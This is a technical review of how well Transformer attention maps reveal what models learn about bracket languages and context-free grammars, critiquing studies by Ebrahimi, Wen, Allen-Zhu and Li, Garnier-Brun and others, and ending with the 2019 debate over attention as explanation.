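In the second layer of the model with a start token, each symbol attended almost entirely to one position: itself, the last unclosed bracket or, if no bracket was open, the start token. In the string `([([])])`, one of the four heads followed this pattern.

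To measure the pattern, Ebrahimi and colleagues called a string compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket, at least one head gave its largest weight to the last bracket still open. They excluded closing brackets that leave nothing open, because the model without a start token has no suitable position to attend to there.

For the model trained with a start token, every string with two bracket types was compatible at lengths seen in training, and compatibility stayed high on longer strings. For the model trained without one, compatibility was close to zero, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where its predictions were nearly perfect. The original study therefore already included a model that had learned the language at its training lengths without stack-like attention.

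The stack-like model got 58.8% of the longest two-type strings right. Each string requires more than a hundred predictions, and one mistake is enough to fail it. If mistakes were independent and equally likely everywhere, this score would mean that about 99.5% of single predictions were right. However, most of the mistakes came after position 80, and accuracy fell with nesting, from about 94% at a depth of 10 to 72% at a depth of 20. The LSTM, which has no attention, did better on the same strings.

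Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the network performs computations similar to those of a stack automaton. Their main quantitative evidence is a correlation of at least 0.9 between accuracy and compatibility across string lengths from 50 to 100. But both quantities fall as strings get longer, so they would correlate even if the attention pattern had no effect on the predictions. Comparing strings of the same length would be more informative. If the attention pattern matters, the model should fail mostly on the strings where the pattern breaks down.

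### Counting with flat attention

With one bracket type, a model only has to count. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) studies 27 formal languages, including several that can be recognized with counters alone. One of these is Shuffle-Dyck, in which brackets of different types may cross.

They first built a Transformer for it by hand. The model uses uniform attention to compute depth divided by position for each bracket type, as Yao and colleagues later did in the first layer of their two-layer construction.

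Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained Transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. For Shuffle-Dyck with two bracket types, every version scored 100% at that length. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the results depended on how the model received information about position. A model with only a causal mask scored 93.0%, one with absolute position encodings scored 63.3%, and one with relative encodings scored 3.8%, while the LSTM stayed at 100%.

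They report that the intermediate vectors of the trained models correlate strongly with the construction. This evidence comes from hidden vectors rather than attention maps, which are flat in the construction and do not show the counting.

Counting may also explain part of the effect of the start token. With one bracket type, a model only has to detect whether the depth is above zero, and depth divided by position is enough for that. With two types, a counting layer has to supply the depth itself, and a uniform head without a start token cannot distinguish `(` from `((`. This fits the results of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose model without the token did well on one type but very poorly on two. They suggested that the token helps by representing an empty stack. Both explanations could hold, since the first layer could use the token to count and the second could use it to represent the empty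 stack.

### How much the maps differ between training runs

Wen and colleagues asked whether stack-like attention is the usual result of training. They trained their main models, which had two layers with one head each, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer maps mostly did not match the stack-like pattern. The maps also varied with the random starting weights and with whether the model used position encodings.

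The accuracy figure is not comparable with the earlier one because Wen and colleagues tested a single prediction per string, the type of a closing bracket given everything before it. If its errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per prediction would get all 13 closing brackets of a 26-bracket string right only about two thirds of the time. Some of the models may therefore have been less reliable at their training length than those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, although 97% is a minimum and many could have scored higher.

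To measure how much the maps differed, they trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting matrices on the same input. The distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells:

$$\text{Variation}(A,B) = \sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-B_{ij}\right)^2.$$

The first three rows of the table come from a single input, `[[[[]]]](((())))`, which contains both bracket types at every depth. The last three come from a second experiment on 40 inputs of 19 brackets each. That experiment used a slightly different architecture, two or three bracket types, and a maximum depth of 4 or 8.

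| Attention matrices compared | Average variation | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer, with position encodings | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Second layer, without position encodings | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Second layer, with a minimal first layer | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| First layer | 0.05–0.23 | 3.33 |
| Second layer | 5.1–9.3 | 3.33 |
| Third layer, where there is one | 23.6–25.7 | 3.33 |

Wen and colleagues take the closeness of 2.20 and 2.27 to the random value as a sign that different starting points lead to very different attention. The random value is a weak yardstick, though. A random row usually spreads its weight over many positions, so two random rows tend to be similar. Over ten positions, two rows drawn uniformly from all possible ones have an expected squared distance of

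$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n(n+1)} = \frac{18}{110} \approx 0.16,$$

while two rows that put all their weight on different positions are 2 apart. Two models that disagreed completely in two rows and agreed in all the others would have a variation of 4, well above the random value. A variation of 2.20 could therefore come from one important row or from small differences in many.

Values far above the random one are more informative, because only concentrated attention can produce them. In the three-layer models, the third-layer matrices were about 24 apart. No row can contribute more than 2, so on average two runs must have differed in at least 12 rows. Wen and colleagues found something similar with bracket prefixes that need not be complete strings, where the variation was 11.92 with position encodings and 14.51 without. They traced the higher figure to a split between two nonrandom, easily described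 patterns, with some models attending mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first.

First-layer attention barely varied between runs. In the three-layer models it was close to uniform, as it is in the constructions that use this layer to compute depth. This was the only predicted pattern that recurred. It is modest evidence of counting, however, because a head whose query and key matrices have stayed small also attends almost uniformly.

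The results for the minimal first layer are harder to reconcile with the theory. In these models, the second layer receives only the type and depth of each bracket, and the balance condition still leaves more than half of the relevant attention scores free. Yet the attention maps from the 40 runs ended up close together, at 0.24, and 30 runs on prefixes gave 0.34. The trained models apparently varied much less than the theorem allows. Wen and colleagues suggest that constraining the first layer leads training to similar solutions. If so, much of the variation in ordinary models may come from differences in the first layer's output. The 40 maps may also be similar because attention was spread almost evenly in every run.

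Wen and colleagues tried three ways of encoding bracket type and depth in these restricted models: a separate entry for every combination, separate entries for type and for depth, and the points on a circle that Yao and colleagues had used. The attention maps still differed between encodings and between learning rates, and most were not stack-like.

The variation score also doesn't measure whether a map follows the grammar. Forty identical maps would have a variation of zero whether they were stack-like or uniform. As with any distance between attention maps, two heads that are far apart may still produce the same output.

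### Uniform attention and longer strings

The models with fixed uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy, which confirms in practice what Wen and colleagues had proved, at least for short strings with shallow nesting. These models did not need attention that depends on the brackets, but because their attention was fixed, their success does not show how a model with trainable attention uses it.

Models trained in the ordinary way did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues conclude that such models had not found the correct parsing algorithm. They then looked at whether failure on long strings goes with imbalance, meaning that matched brackets fail to cancel. Their measure of imbalance divides the remainder that a matched pair leaves in the head's output by the size of the output on a short prefix, and averages the result over types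 and depths:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|u_o+u_c\|}{P}\right].$$

Models with a minimal first layer and a higher $\beta$ tended to be less accurate on long strings. The team then added a penalty to the training objective to reduce the imbalance. Before a string $s$, they placed a block $p_r$ of $r$ nested pairs, such as `[()]`, which is already closed and so should not affect what follows. The penalty is the squared change in the model's predictions $T$ for $s$:

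$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}_{r,\,p_r}\left[\left\|T(s \mid p_r s) - T(s)\right\|^2\right].$$

The penalty lowered the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings. This doesn't show that better-balanced attention caused the improvement, because the penalty applies to the model's predictions and not directly to its attention. It directly trains the model to ignore completed brackets, which is most of what longer strings require, and it could have improved accuracy by changing any part of the network.

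The experiments on prefixes give another reason for caution. The penalty again reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy, but imbalance and accuracy were not correlated across the models. Also, because $\beta$ depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, it measures the whole head and cannot be read off a heat map.

### Tidy patterns in models that copy

If good models can have unreadable maps, it is also worth testing whether a readable map reveals what a model does. The models that Wen and colleagues trained to copy bracket strings provide a test, because copying requires no information about nesting.

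The attention maps still showed tidy patterns. In one four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, a second-layer head attended to particular bracket types, a third-layer head attended to closing brackets, and a fourth-layer head did not attend to one type at all. In another four-layer model, some heads attended to closing brackets and others to the current position. Only attention to the current position helps with copying. A researcher who didn't know the task could easily have mistaken the heads that attended to closing brackets for part of a bracket matcher.

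The examples show that such a mistake is possible, but not how common it is, since Wen and colleagues present a few selected models and no count. They also infer that the heads are irrelevant from the nature of the task, without testing this by removing them. The copying models were imperfect, and a one-layer model with the same kind of pattern was only a little over 90% accurate, so some of the tidy heads may have made the output worse.

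On a less sceptical view, the copying test is stronger evidence against reading meaning into simple attention patterns than against reading it into stack-like ones. A head can easily come to separate opening from closing brackets, or one type from another, because the token vectors contain these distinctions from the start. Such a preference is not evidence that the head tracks nesting. To pick out the last unclosed bracket, a head would need to combine information from many positions, which is much less likely to happen by accident in a model that only copies.

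### Readable patterns other than stacks

The conclusion that trained models are hard to interpret depends on what counts as interpretable. Wen and colleagues explicitly define an interpretable pattern as the stack-like one that Ebrahimi's and Yao's teams had proposed. They chose this definition because earlier disputes about attention had often depended on unstated ones. A fixed definition makes their claim testable, but it also classifies every other readable pattern as uninterpretable.

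Several of the observed patterns have a natural interpretation. A first layer with flat attention may be counting. A second-layer head that attends mostly to the first position may be doing nothing for that token, as attention sinks often do. A head that attends to its own position is easy to describe, even if its purpose is unclear. The study could instead have scored the maps against several mechanisms chosen in advance, such as matching positions by depth. The result supports the narrower conclusion that this kind of training does not usually produce stack-like attention.

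The later study also did not repeat the original experiment. The earlier models had four heads per layer and vectors with 256 entries, while most of the later ones had a single head and vectors with 50. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained on longer strings with no limit on depth, and their score required only one of the four heads to match. A single head has to supply everything the second layer needs from other positions, so it may have less room to specialize. The two studies are consistent if stack-like heads arise only in some set-ups.

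A looser definition also has dangers, as a thesis from Universidad ORT Uruguay illustrates. In *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*, Molinolo De Ferrari (2024) trained two-layer classifiers to separate balanced strings from random ones. Models that could see the whole string scored 100%, with one bracket type and with three. In the maps for one bracket type, the first layer linked brackets of the same kind, and the second linked opening brackets to closing ones. He interpreted this to mean that the model first grouped similar brackets and then paired them.

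The attention in these models could not have paired brackets, because the models had neither a causal mask nor position encodings. As Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, such a Transformer is insensitive to order. Its attention layers give every round opening bracket in a string the same vector, so each weight depends only on the two symbols it connects and on how many of each symbol the string contains. The maps for `()()` and `(())` therefore contain the same weights in a different arrangement, although the strings have different trees.

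A classifier can label most random strings correctly without using the order of the brackets, because most have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. But counting alone doesn't explain a perfect score, since about a fifth of random unbalanced strings of 12 brackets of one type have equal numbers of each. Either the test data contained few such strings, or the final classification step had access to order in some other way.

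Molinolo De Ferrari also found that models with a causal mask scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and attributed this to the mask. Later results make this explanation unlikely. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 classifiers with a causal mask on one bracket type, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy on data like their training data.

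The study by Li and colleagues also comes closest to a fair test of readable attention patterns other than stacks. The training data contained balanced strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed either by comparing the two totals or by checking the nesting. To see which rule a model had learned, they tested it on strings such as `())(()`, which has equal totals but a closing bracket that comes before its opening bracket.

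They looked at the attention row of the final token, from which the model makes its decision. A position is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(()`, only position 3 is a violation. A head counted as hierarchical if a single threshold separated its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. This definition concerns depth rather than which bracket matches which.

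Models with at least one hierarchical head on ordinary data were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. This held for two-layer and three-layer models separately. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. In deeper models, these heads never appeared in the first layer, where a head can use position and bracket type but not depth. Position alone therefore probably could not produce the pattern.

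So an exactly defined attention pattern, measured over many models, carried information about what the models had learned. This doesn't show that the models relied on these heads, and interventions by Li and colleagues suggest that some of the heads made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule.

In the same study, the rule that a two- or three-layer model learned depended on its settings and random seed, even though all the models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Two models' attention maps may therefore differ because the models follow different rules, not because they carry out the same rule in different ways. This could explain part of the variation that Wen and colleagues reported, since their ordinary models also failed on long strings, possibly for different reasons. To separate the two cases, researchers would have to compare the attention maps of models that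 still agree on strings much longer or more deeply nested than the training data.

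## Attention maps of models trained on richer grammars

In a bracket language, the tree links each closing bracket to one earlier position, and that match never has to be reconsidered. Richer grammars have several kinds of phrase at several levels, and a short stretch of symbols may fit more than one of them. Attention could follow such a tree in many ways, so it is less obvious what to look for in a map. Allen-Zhu and Li developed a way to score attention against these trees. They also trained models whose attention could not follow the tree, and these models learned the grammars too.

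### Seven-level grammars

The study's main grammars have seven levels, with the root at the top, five levels of three nonterminals each below it, and the terminals 1, 2 and 3 at the bottom. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so a string has between $2^6 = 64$ and $3^6 = 729$ symbols. In the hardest grammar, each nonterminal has three or four rules, and half the strings are longer than about 247 symbols.

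These grammars are harder to learn when they have few symbols, because the same short sequences recur in different phrases. Grammars with up to 81 nonterminals on a level were among the easiest to learn, as was one that Allen-Zhu and Li derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with hand-annotated parse trees. Strings from the Treebank grammar average 28 symbols, and a model with about 135,000 parameters could generate grammatical ones roughly 95% of the time.

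Models that small could not learn the hardest grammar, so the main experiments used the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. These models are over fifty times the size of Ebrahimi and colleagues' bracket models. The standard version represents each position by its own vector. Two other versions make attention depend on the distance between positions. One uses learned relative encodings, and the other uses rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys. Each model trained on 4.9 billion newly generated symbols.

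### Subtracting the effect of distance

The attention weights of the trained models depended mainly on distance, even in the version with absolute positions. Some heads concentrated on nearby symbols and others covered much longer ranges. A nearby constituent boundary would therefore get a large weight simply because it was close.

To remove this position bias, Allen-Zhu and Li took each head separately and averaged its weights over all strings and all pairs of positions the same distance apart. They then subtracted this average from each weight:

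$$\bar A_p = \operatorname{average}\left\{A_{ij} : i-j=p\right\}, \qquad B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \bar A_{i-j}.$$

If a head's attention weights depend only on distance, $B_{ij}$ is zero everywhere. A positive $B_{ij}$ means that position $i$ attends more to position $j$ than the distance between them would predict.

The subtraction matters in a stretch such as 3 1 1 1 2, where one phrase ends at position 3 and another at position 5. Suppose position 5 puts a weight of 0.35 on position 4 and 0.30 on position 3, and the head's average weights at distances 1 and 2 are 0.40 and 0.20. The largest weight is on position 4, which is inside a phrase. Subtracting the averages leaves −0.05 for position 4 and +0.10 for position 3, the boundary.

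The excess weight was highest on constituent boundaries and dropped quickly one or two symbols to either side. It was higher still when the attending position was also a boundary, though the drop to either side was then less sharp. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to ambiguity, because a model may need to read a few more symbols before it can tell that a phrase has ended. When they measured the distance between boundaries in phrases instead of symbols, boundaries at each level attended most to the nearest boundary at every level, including their own, and the excess fell as more phrases came in between. Different layers gave more weight to boundaries at different levels of the tree.

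These are averages over many strings, so they don't rely on a hand-picked heat map. But a positive excess does not show what share of its weight a head puts on boundaries, and subtracting the average for each distance does not remove the effect of the symbols themselves.

In the hardest grammar, the symbol 3 ends a lowest-level phrase in only one of the ten rules that produce terminals. If the three lowest nonterminals were equally common, 3 would appear at 11% of the ends of these phrases and at 58% of the positions just after them. A head that just gave little attention to 3s would therefore show excess attention at boundaries, and the excess would disappear one symbol later. Every higher boundary is also the end of a lowest-level phrase, so the head would seem to favour higher boundaries too.

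A preference for certain symbols could produce part of the result about nearest boundaries. In a softmax, the effects of distance and content multiply, but the correction subtracts the average weight for each distance. Suppose a head gives 1s and 2s a fifth more weight than the average for their distance. The excess is 0.04 where that average is 0.20, but only 0.002 where it is 0.01. The nearer boundary therefore gets the larger excess, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on phrase structure. Averaging separately for each symbol and distance would test this explanation, as would scoring each map against the tree of another string. Symbol preferences are less likely to explain why different layers favour different levels.

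### The dynamic-programming interpretation

Allen-Zhu and Li interpret the boundary pattern as a sign of dynamic programming. A parser of this kind fills in a table whose entries $T(k,i,a)$ record whether the nonterminal $a$ can generate the symbols from $k+1$ to $i$. For a rule that replaces $a$ with $b\,c$, the parser combines two shorter phrases into a longer one:

$$T(k,j,b)\ \text{and}\ T(j,i,c)\ \Longrightarrow\ T(k,i,a).$$

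In 3 1 1 1 2, for example, the parser joins the two 8s to form an 11.

The link to attention depends on where the model stores these entries. Probes supplied the evidence. For each position, a probe had to name the nonterminal above it at every level of the tree, using a weighted sum of linear functions of the hidden vectors $E_m$:

$$G_i = \sum_{r}\sum_m w^{(r)}_{im}\, f_r(E_m).$$

The weights $w^{(r)}_{im}$ depend on the positions but not on the string, so the probe cannot adapt them to each tree. It generally needs vectors from many positions, because the first symbol of a phrase is not enough to identify the phrase. At the end of a phrase, however, the vectors at that position and its immediate neighbours were enough.

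If the model stores the first 8 near position 3 and the second near position 5, position 5 has to read from position 3 so that the model can combine the two and recognise the 11. In general, to apply a rule, the model must read from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it, and attention scores are higher between these positions.

Generating a string also requires a second table, which records what may come next at each point. For example, if an 11 may begin at position 1 and the first three symbols form an 8, another 8 may follow. To work this out, the model has to attend from position 3 to the boundary just before those symbols, where it would have stored that an 11 could begin. That boundary may be at a different level of the tree, and the models also favoured attention between levels.

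Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the necessary entries of the dynamic programming table are in the hidden vectors and the necessary reads are in the attention maps, whichever way the model fills in the table. They call this strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. They do not claim to have identified a particular program, since the same table can be filled in exponentially many ways.

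The argument is incomplete because other parsers make the same reads. A parser that builds one tree from the bottom up and never considers alternatives also joins each finished phrase to its left neighbour. Dynamic programming instead keeps several possible analyses of an ambiguous stretch, such as 1 1, until later symbols resolve the ambiguity. Attention between the boundaries of the correct tree does not show whether the model kept more than one analysis. The models' accurate predictions suggest that they handle ambiguity somehow, but this evidence comes from their behaviour, not the maps.

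### Learning the same grammars with fixed attention

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two models whose attention weights did not depend on the symbols. The position-only model learned how much weight to give each distance and used the same weights for every string. The uniform model's weights were fixed before training. Each of its layers had eight heads, which averaged the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 symbols. Neither model could single out the boundaries of a particular string.

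To compare the models, they measured how far each one's predictions were from the true probabilities. With $p^*$ for the grammar's probabilities and $p$ for the model's, the divergence after a given prefix is

$$\sum_t p^*(t \mid \text{prefix})\,\log\frac{p^*(t \mid \text{prefix})}{p(t \mid \text{prefix})},$$

which they averaged over all the positions in 20,000 strings. The table gives the results for the hardest grammar, along with the percentage of nonterminals that the probes identified correctly at three levels.

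| Model | Divergence | Lowest nonterminals | Middle level | Level nearest the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, absolute positions | 0.00455 | 100 | 94.3 | 85.9 |
| Relative positions | 0.00043 | 100 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Rotary positions | 0.00060 | 100 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Position-only attention | 0.00093 | 100 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Fixed uniform windows | 0.00112 | 100 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | | 71.3 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

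The uniform model's divergence was about a quarter of the standard model's. Over a string of 250 symbols, the divergences added up to 1.14 for the standard model, 0.28 for the uniform model and 0.11 for the model with relative positions. On the easiest of the five main grammars, the uniform model had the lowest divergence, at 0.00004.

A probe also recovered the tree from the uniform model's hidden vectors at least as well as from the standard model's at every level in the table. The untrained baseline shows how well a probe can do when the model has learned nothing. This baseline is high near the root partly because three of the root's four rules start with the same symbol, so position alone is informative there. The uniform model still scored 25 points above it.

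The comparison between the uniform and standard models is not entirely fair, because the uniform model used vectors with 1,024 entries instead of 768. If its feed-forward networks had the usual proportions, its layers contained about 126 million parameters, against 85 million for the standard model, even though it had no query or key matrices. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each configuration only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

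Comparing the relative-position model with the position-only model is a better test of what the symbols add, because the two designs differ only in that the second lacks the content-dependent part of attention. Removing that part roughly doubled the divergence on the hardest grammar, from 0.00043 to 0.00093. On the third-hardest, the divergence rose from 0.00023 to 0.00027, and on the easiest it did not rise. Content-dependent attention therefore seems to help more as the grammar gets harder, although each figure comes from a single run.

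The uniform model may carry information about the tree in its value vectors. If the lower layers detect where short phrases end, the value vectors at those positions could be long and the others close to zero, so even a uniform average would contain mostly information from boundaries. Heads with windows of different lengths would also indicate roughly how far away the information came from. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test whether the uniform model works like this, but Wen and colleagues' uniform-attention construction for brackets uses the same general idea.

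Models with fixed attention can learn these grammars and encode their trees without the boundary pattern, so the pattern is not needed to explain either ability. Dynamic programming does not require it either. The hand-built parser of Zhao and colleagues attends by position alone, as does the construction of Nandakumar and colleagues, who leave the link to trained models for future work.

The result shows that another solution exists, but the standard model may still use its boundary attention. The uniform model adapted to fixed attention throughout its training, whereas the standard model could attend to boundaries and may have come to depend on them.

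The result may also be specific to grammars like these, in which distance is unusually informative. All the terminals are at the same depth, so a lowest-level phrase always has two or three symbols, and a phrase one level up has between four and nine. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on grammars with unbalanced trees and repeated the probing experiments on some of them, but they report attention results only for the balanced grammars.

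In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each terminal with a set of tokens, as a grammar of English might replace "noun" with actual nouns. When the sets did not overlap and had 90 tokens in total, every model generated grammatical strings at least 98% of the time. When the sets overlapped, so that one token could stand for several terminals, and some tokens were more common than others, accuracy was 92.9% with relative positions, 82.6% with position-only attention, 75.2% for the standard model and 64.4% for the uniform one. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that the position-only and uniform models perform much worse than the others on real text. The success of these two models on artificial grammars is therefore a reason to interpret attention maps cautiously, but it does not show that language models in general could do without content-dependent attention.

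### Removing levels of the tree from the data

Another way to test whether attention reflects a tree is to change the tree and retrain the model. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) built a language for this test in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. A root symbol produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. Any pair of symbols has only one possible parent, so the whole tree can be recovered from the string.

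A filter removes the upper levels. With the filter at level $k$, the $2^k$ symbols at that level depend on the root but no longer on one another. Their individual probabilities stay the same, and the tree grows as before below that level. Strong correlations then occur only within blocks of $2^{4-k}$ symbols.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained models with four layers and one head per layer to fill in a hidden symbol. Unlike the models above, these had no causal mask. They averaged the attention maps over 10,000 strings.

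| Filter level $k$ | Size of the correlated blocks | Averaged attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full tree) | 16 | Nested blocks that follow the levels of the tree |
| 1 | 8 | Similar to the full tree |
| 2 | 4 | Blocks of up to about four symbols |
| 3 | 2 | Mostly nearest neighbours |
| 4 | 1 | Nearly uniform |

With the full tree, the lower layers combined close neighbours and the higher layers combined larger blocks. The results for levels 0 and 1 were similar because the filter at level 1 leaves the tree's shape unchanged. Probe results were consistent with the maps. A model trained on filtered data encoded the nonterminals only up to the level where the filter began.

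This is stronger evidence than a single map that happens to resemble a tree. The pattern disappeared when the filter removed the structure from the data, even though the architecture stayed the same. A pattern caused only by the architecture or by a general preference for nearby symbols would have remained.

Every string in this language has a tree of the same shape. The first two symbols always share a parent, as do the third and fourth, so a head can match the tree perfectly by attending to fixed positions. The fixed shape is also why averaging the maps over strings works well here. Averaging would blur the boundaries in the variable trees of Allen-Zhu and Li. The maps therefore show that the models learned which positions are related, but not that they can find the phrases in a new string.

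Garnier-Brun and colleagues compare their models with belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree. They prove that a four-layer Transformer can run this algorithm on these strings using only position-based attention. The usual version sends information up four levels and then back down, which would seem to require eight layers. Their construction passes information in both directions at once by storing extra intermediate results in each vector.

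The trained models' predictions came close to the exact probabilities, even on strings of random symbols unlike the training data. This is better evidence than the attention maps that the models approximate the algorithm, because the comparison covers full sets of probabilities and not just the most likely answers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues say the construction does not exactly explain what the trained models compute.

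When the models had to identify the root instead of a hidden symbol, they reached perfect accuracy on the full tree. Their attention maps still showed blocks, but the levels were no longer clearly divided between layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues suggest that this is because the final classifier reads all 16 positions, so no single position has to collect information about the whole tree. A model with three layers did about as well on this task as one with four. Certain training conditions therefore encourage the arrangement of one layer per level, but identifying the root does not depend on it.

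The probing results for hidden-symbol models are compatible with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, although they seem to conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, to fill in hidden symbols, and on their hardest grammar only 77.5% of the nonterminals nearest the root could be recovered from its vectors. They explain that a model can usually work out a missing symbol from the 20 or so symbols around it, so it has little need to learn the upper levels. The results are compatible because every symbol in a string of 16 is that close.

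### Attention maps during training

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) checked whether attention starts to follow the grammar at about the same time as the model learns it. They trained a small GPT-style model on artificial English-like sentences. A context-free grammar determined the order of the parts of speech, and other constraints determined which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not.

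The attention maps were recorded every 1,000 training steps and averaged over 100 sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. At the start, they had no clear structure. Around step 1,000, when the model had become good at producing grammatical sentences, a few strong connections stood out. In sentences with a subject, verb and object, the pattern was mostly stable after about 5,000 steps and then became sharper, with objects attending strongly to the verb before them.

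The maps cannot show whether the attention pattern appeared before, during or after the steep rise in grammatical accuracy, because that rise occurred within about the first 100 steps and the first map after the start of training was recorded at step 1,000. All the sentences also followed a single template, so words of a given type always appeared in the same position. As with the maps for fixed trees, attention to grammar therefore cannot be separated from attention to position.

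In sentences that describe a subject, attention to the subject grew substantially after step 30,000, long after the model had mastered the grammar. By then the model was learning which descriptions suit which subjects, so the change had little to do with syntax. If Lubana and colleagues had looked only at the final maps, they might have mistaken this link between subject and description for part of the sentence's grammar.

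Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to track training in more detail. After 2,500 steps on the hardest grammar, the probes recovered 99.5% of the lowest nonterminals from the standard model's vectors. At the level nearest the root, accuracy was 68.7%, almost the same as for an untrained model, and it took 50,000 steps to reach 80.5%. The relative-position model reached 91.4% in half as many steps. Garnier-Brun and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in their models' predictions, which came to reflect longer-range correlations one level at a time.

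More recent research suggests that this order is not universal. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) divided grammars into subgrammars, each made up of some nonterminals and all the rules that expand them. They proved that a model's divergence from the whole grammar is the sum of its divergences on the top-level subgrammars, weighted by how often each one occurs. The small Transformers they trained improved on all the subgrammars in parallel instead of mastering the simple ones first. The two findings do not directly conflict, because a subgrammar can span several levels of the tree. Schulz and colleagues also note that the earlier work on staged learning they compare with theirs used languages without recursion and tested only the last symbol. Their own models had the most difficulty with deep recursion, even when they performed well overall.

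They also found that models trained on a subgrammar before the full grammar ended up with vectors that better reflected how the grammar divides into parts. But training on the subgrammar first improved final performance only in models that were tiny relative to the grammar. A model's internal structure can therefore reflect the grammar more clearly without the model having learned the grammar any better.

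In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) return to trees that vary from string to string. Each rule produces two or three symbols, as in the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li, so a model has to work out where each phrase begins and ends. The task is to identify the root symbol. Parley and colleagues start with a learning procedure and predict how much data it needs, rather than inspecting a trained model for signs of an algorithm. The procedure groups short sequences that have the same statistical relationship to the root, treats each group as a nonterminal, and repeats this one level up.

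The number of training examples needed to learn to rebuild the tree grows as a power of the number of rules and symbols. Convolutional networks and Transformers both showed the predicted growth. Parley and colleagues argue that a strategy that did not rebuild the tree would need far more data, so learning speed can be used to test for parsing without attention maps. This evidence is still indirect, since another procedure might need the same amount of data.

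Parley and colleagues write in their introduction that earlier work, including that of Allen-Zhu and Li, has shown that Transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, the first half of the Inside–Outside algorithm. The attention results do not justify a claim this strong. The models with fixed uniform windows matched the standard model in both prediction and encoding, and no one has established which algorithm either kind of model runs.

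## Tests that change or simplify the attention weights

Allen-Zhu and Li's models with fixed attention learned their grammars without attending to phrase boundaries. This does not show whether a model that does attend to boundaries depends on doing so. The most direct test is to change the attention weights inside a trained model, run the rest as usual and compare the outputs. Researchers developed several versions of this test in 2019, during a dispute about whether attention weights explain the decisions of text classifiers.

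### Attention as explanation

Most of the classifiers in the dispute were not Transformers. An LSTM read the text in both directions and produced a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gave each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction depended only on the weighted average:

$$\hat y = f\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. They tested this in two ways, keeping the vectors $h_t$ fixed. In one test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In the other, they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the originals that left the output almost the same:

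$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JS}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 \sum_c \left|\hat y_c(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y_c(\alpha)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

In one example, the model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, and its weights highlighted the word "waste". Alternative weights that highlighted "was" gave the same score, and shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace often found such alternatives whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output considerably, probably because a few words in the record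 were decisive.

Jain and Wallace measured the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word. The correlation depended heavily on the network below the attention layer. For film reviews, it was 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately. For a question-answering task that required two supporting facts, it was 0.17 with the LSTM and 0.84 with the simpler network. An LSTM's vector for "was" can also contain information about "waste", so the weight on one word's vector may apply to information from several words.

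Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased weights instead of rearranging them. They set the weights in a set $E$ to zero and rescaled the others:

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \sum_{r \in E} \alpha_r} \quad \text{for } t \notin E.$$

Without the rescaling, the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. The tests used classifiers with five or ten classes and changed only the last attention layer.

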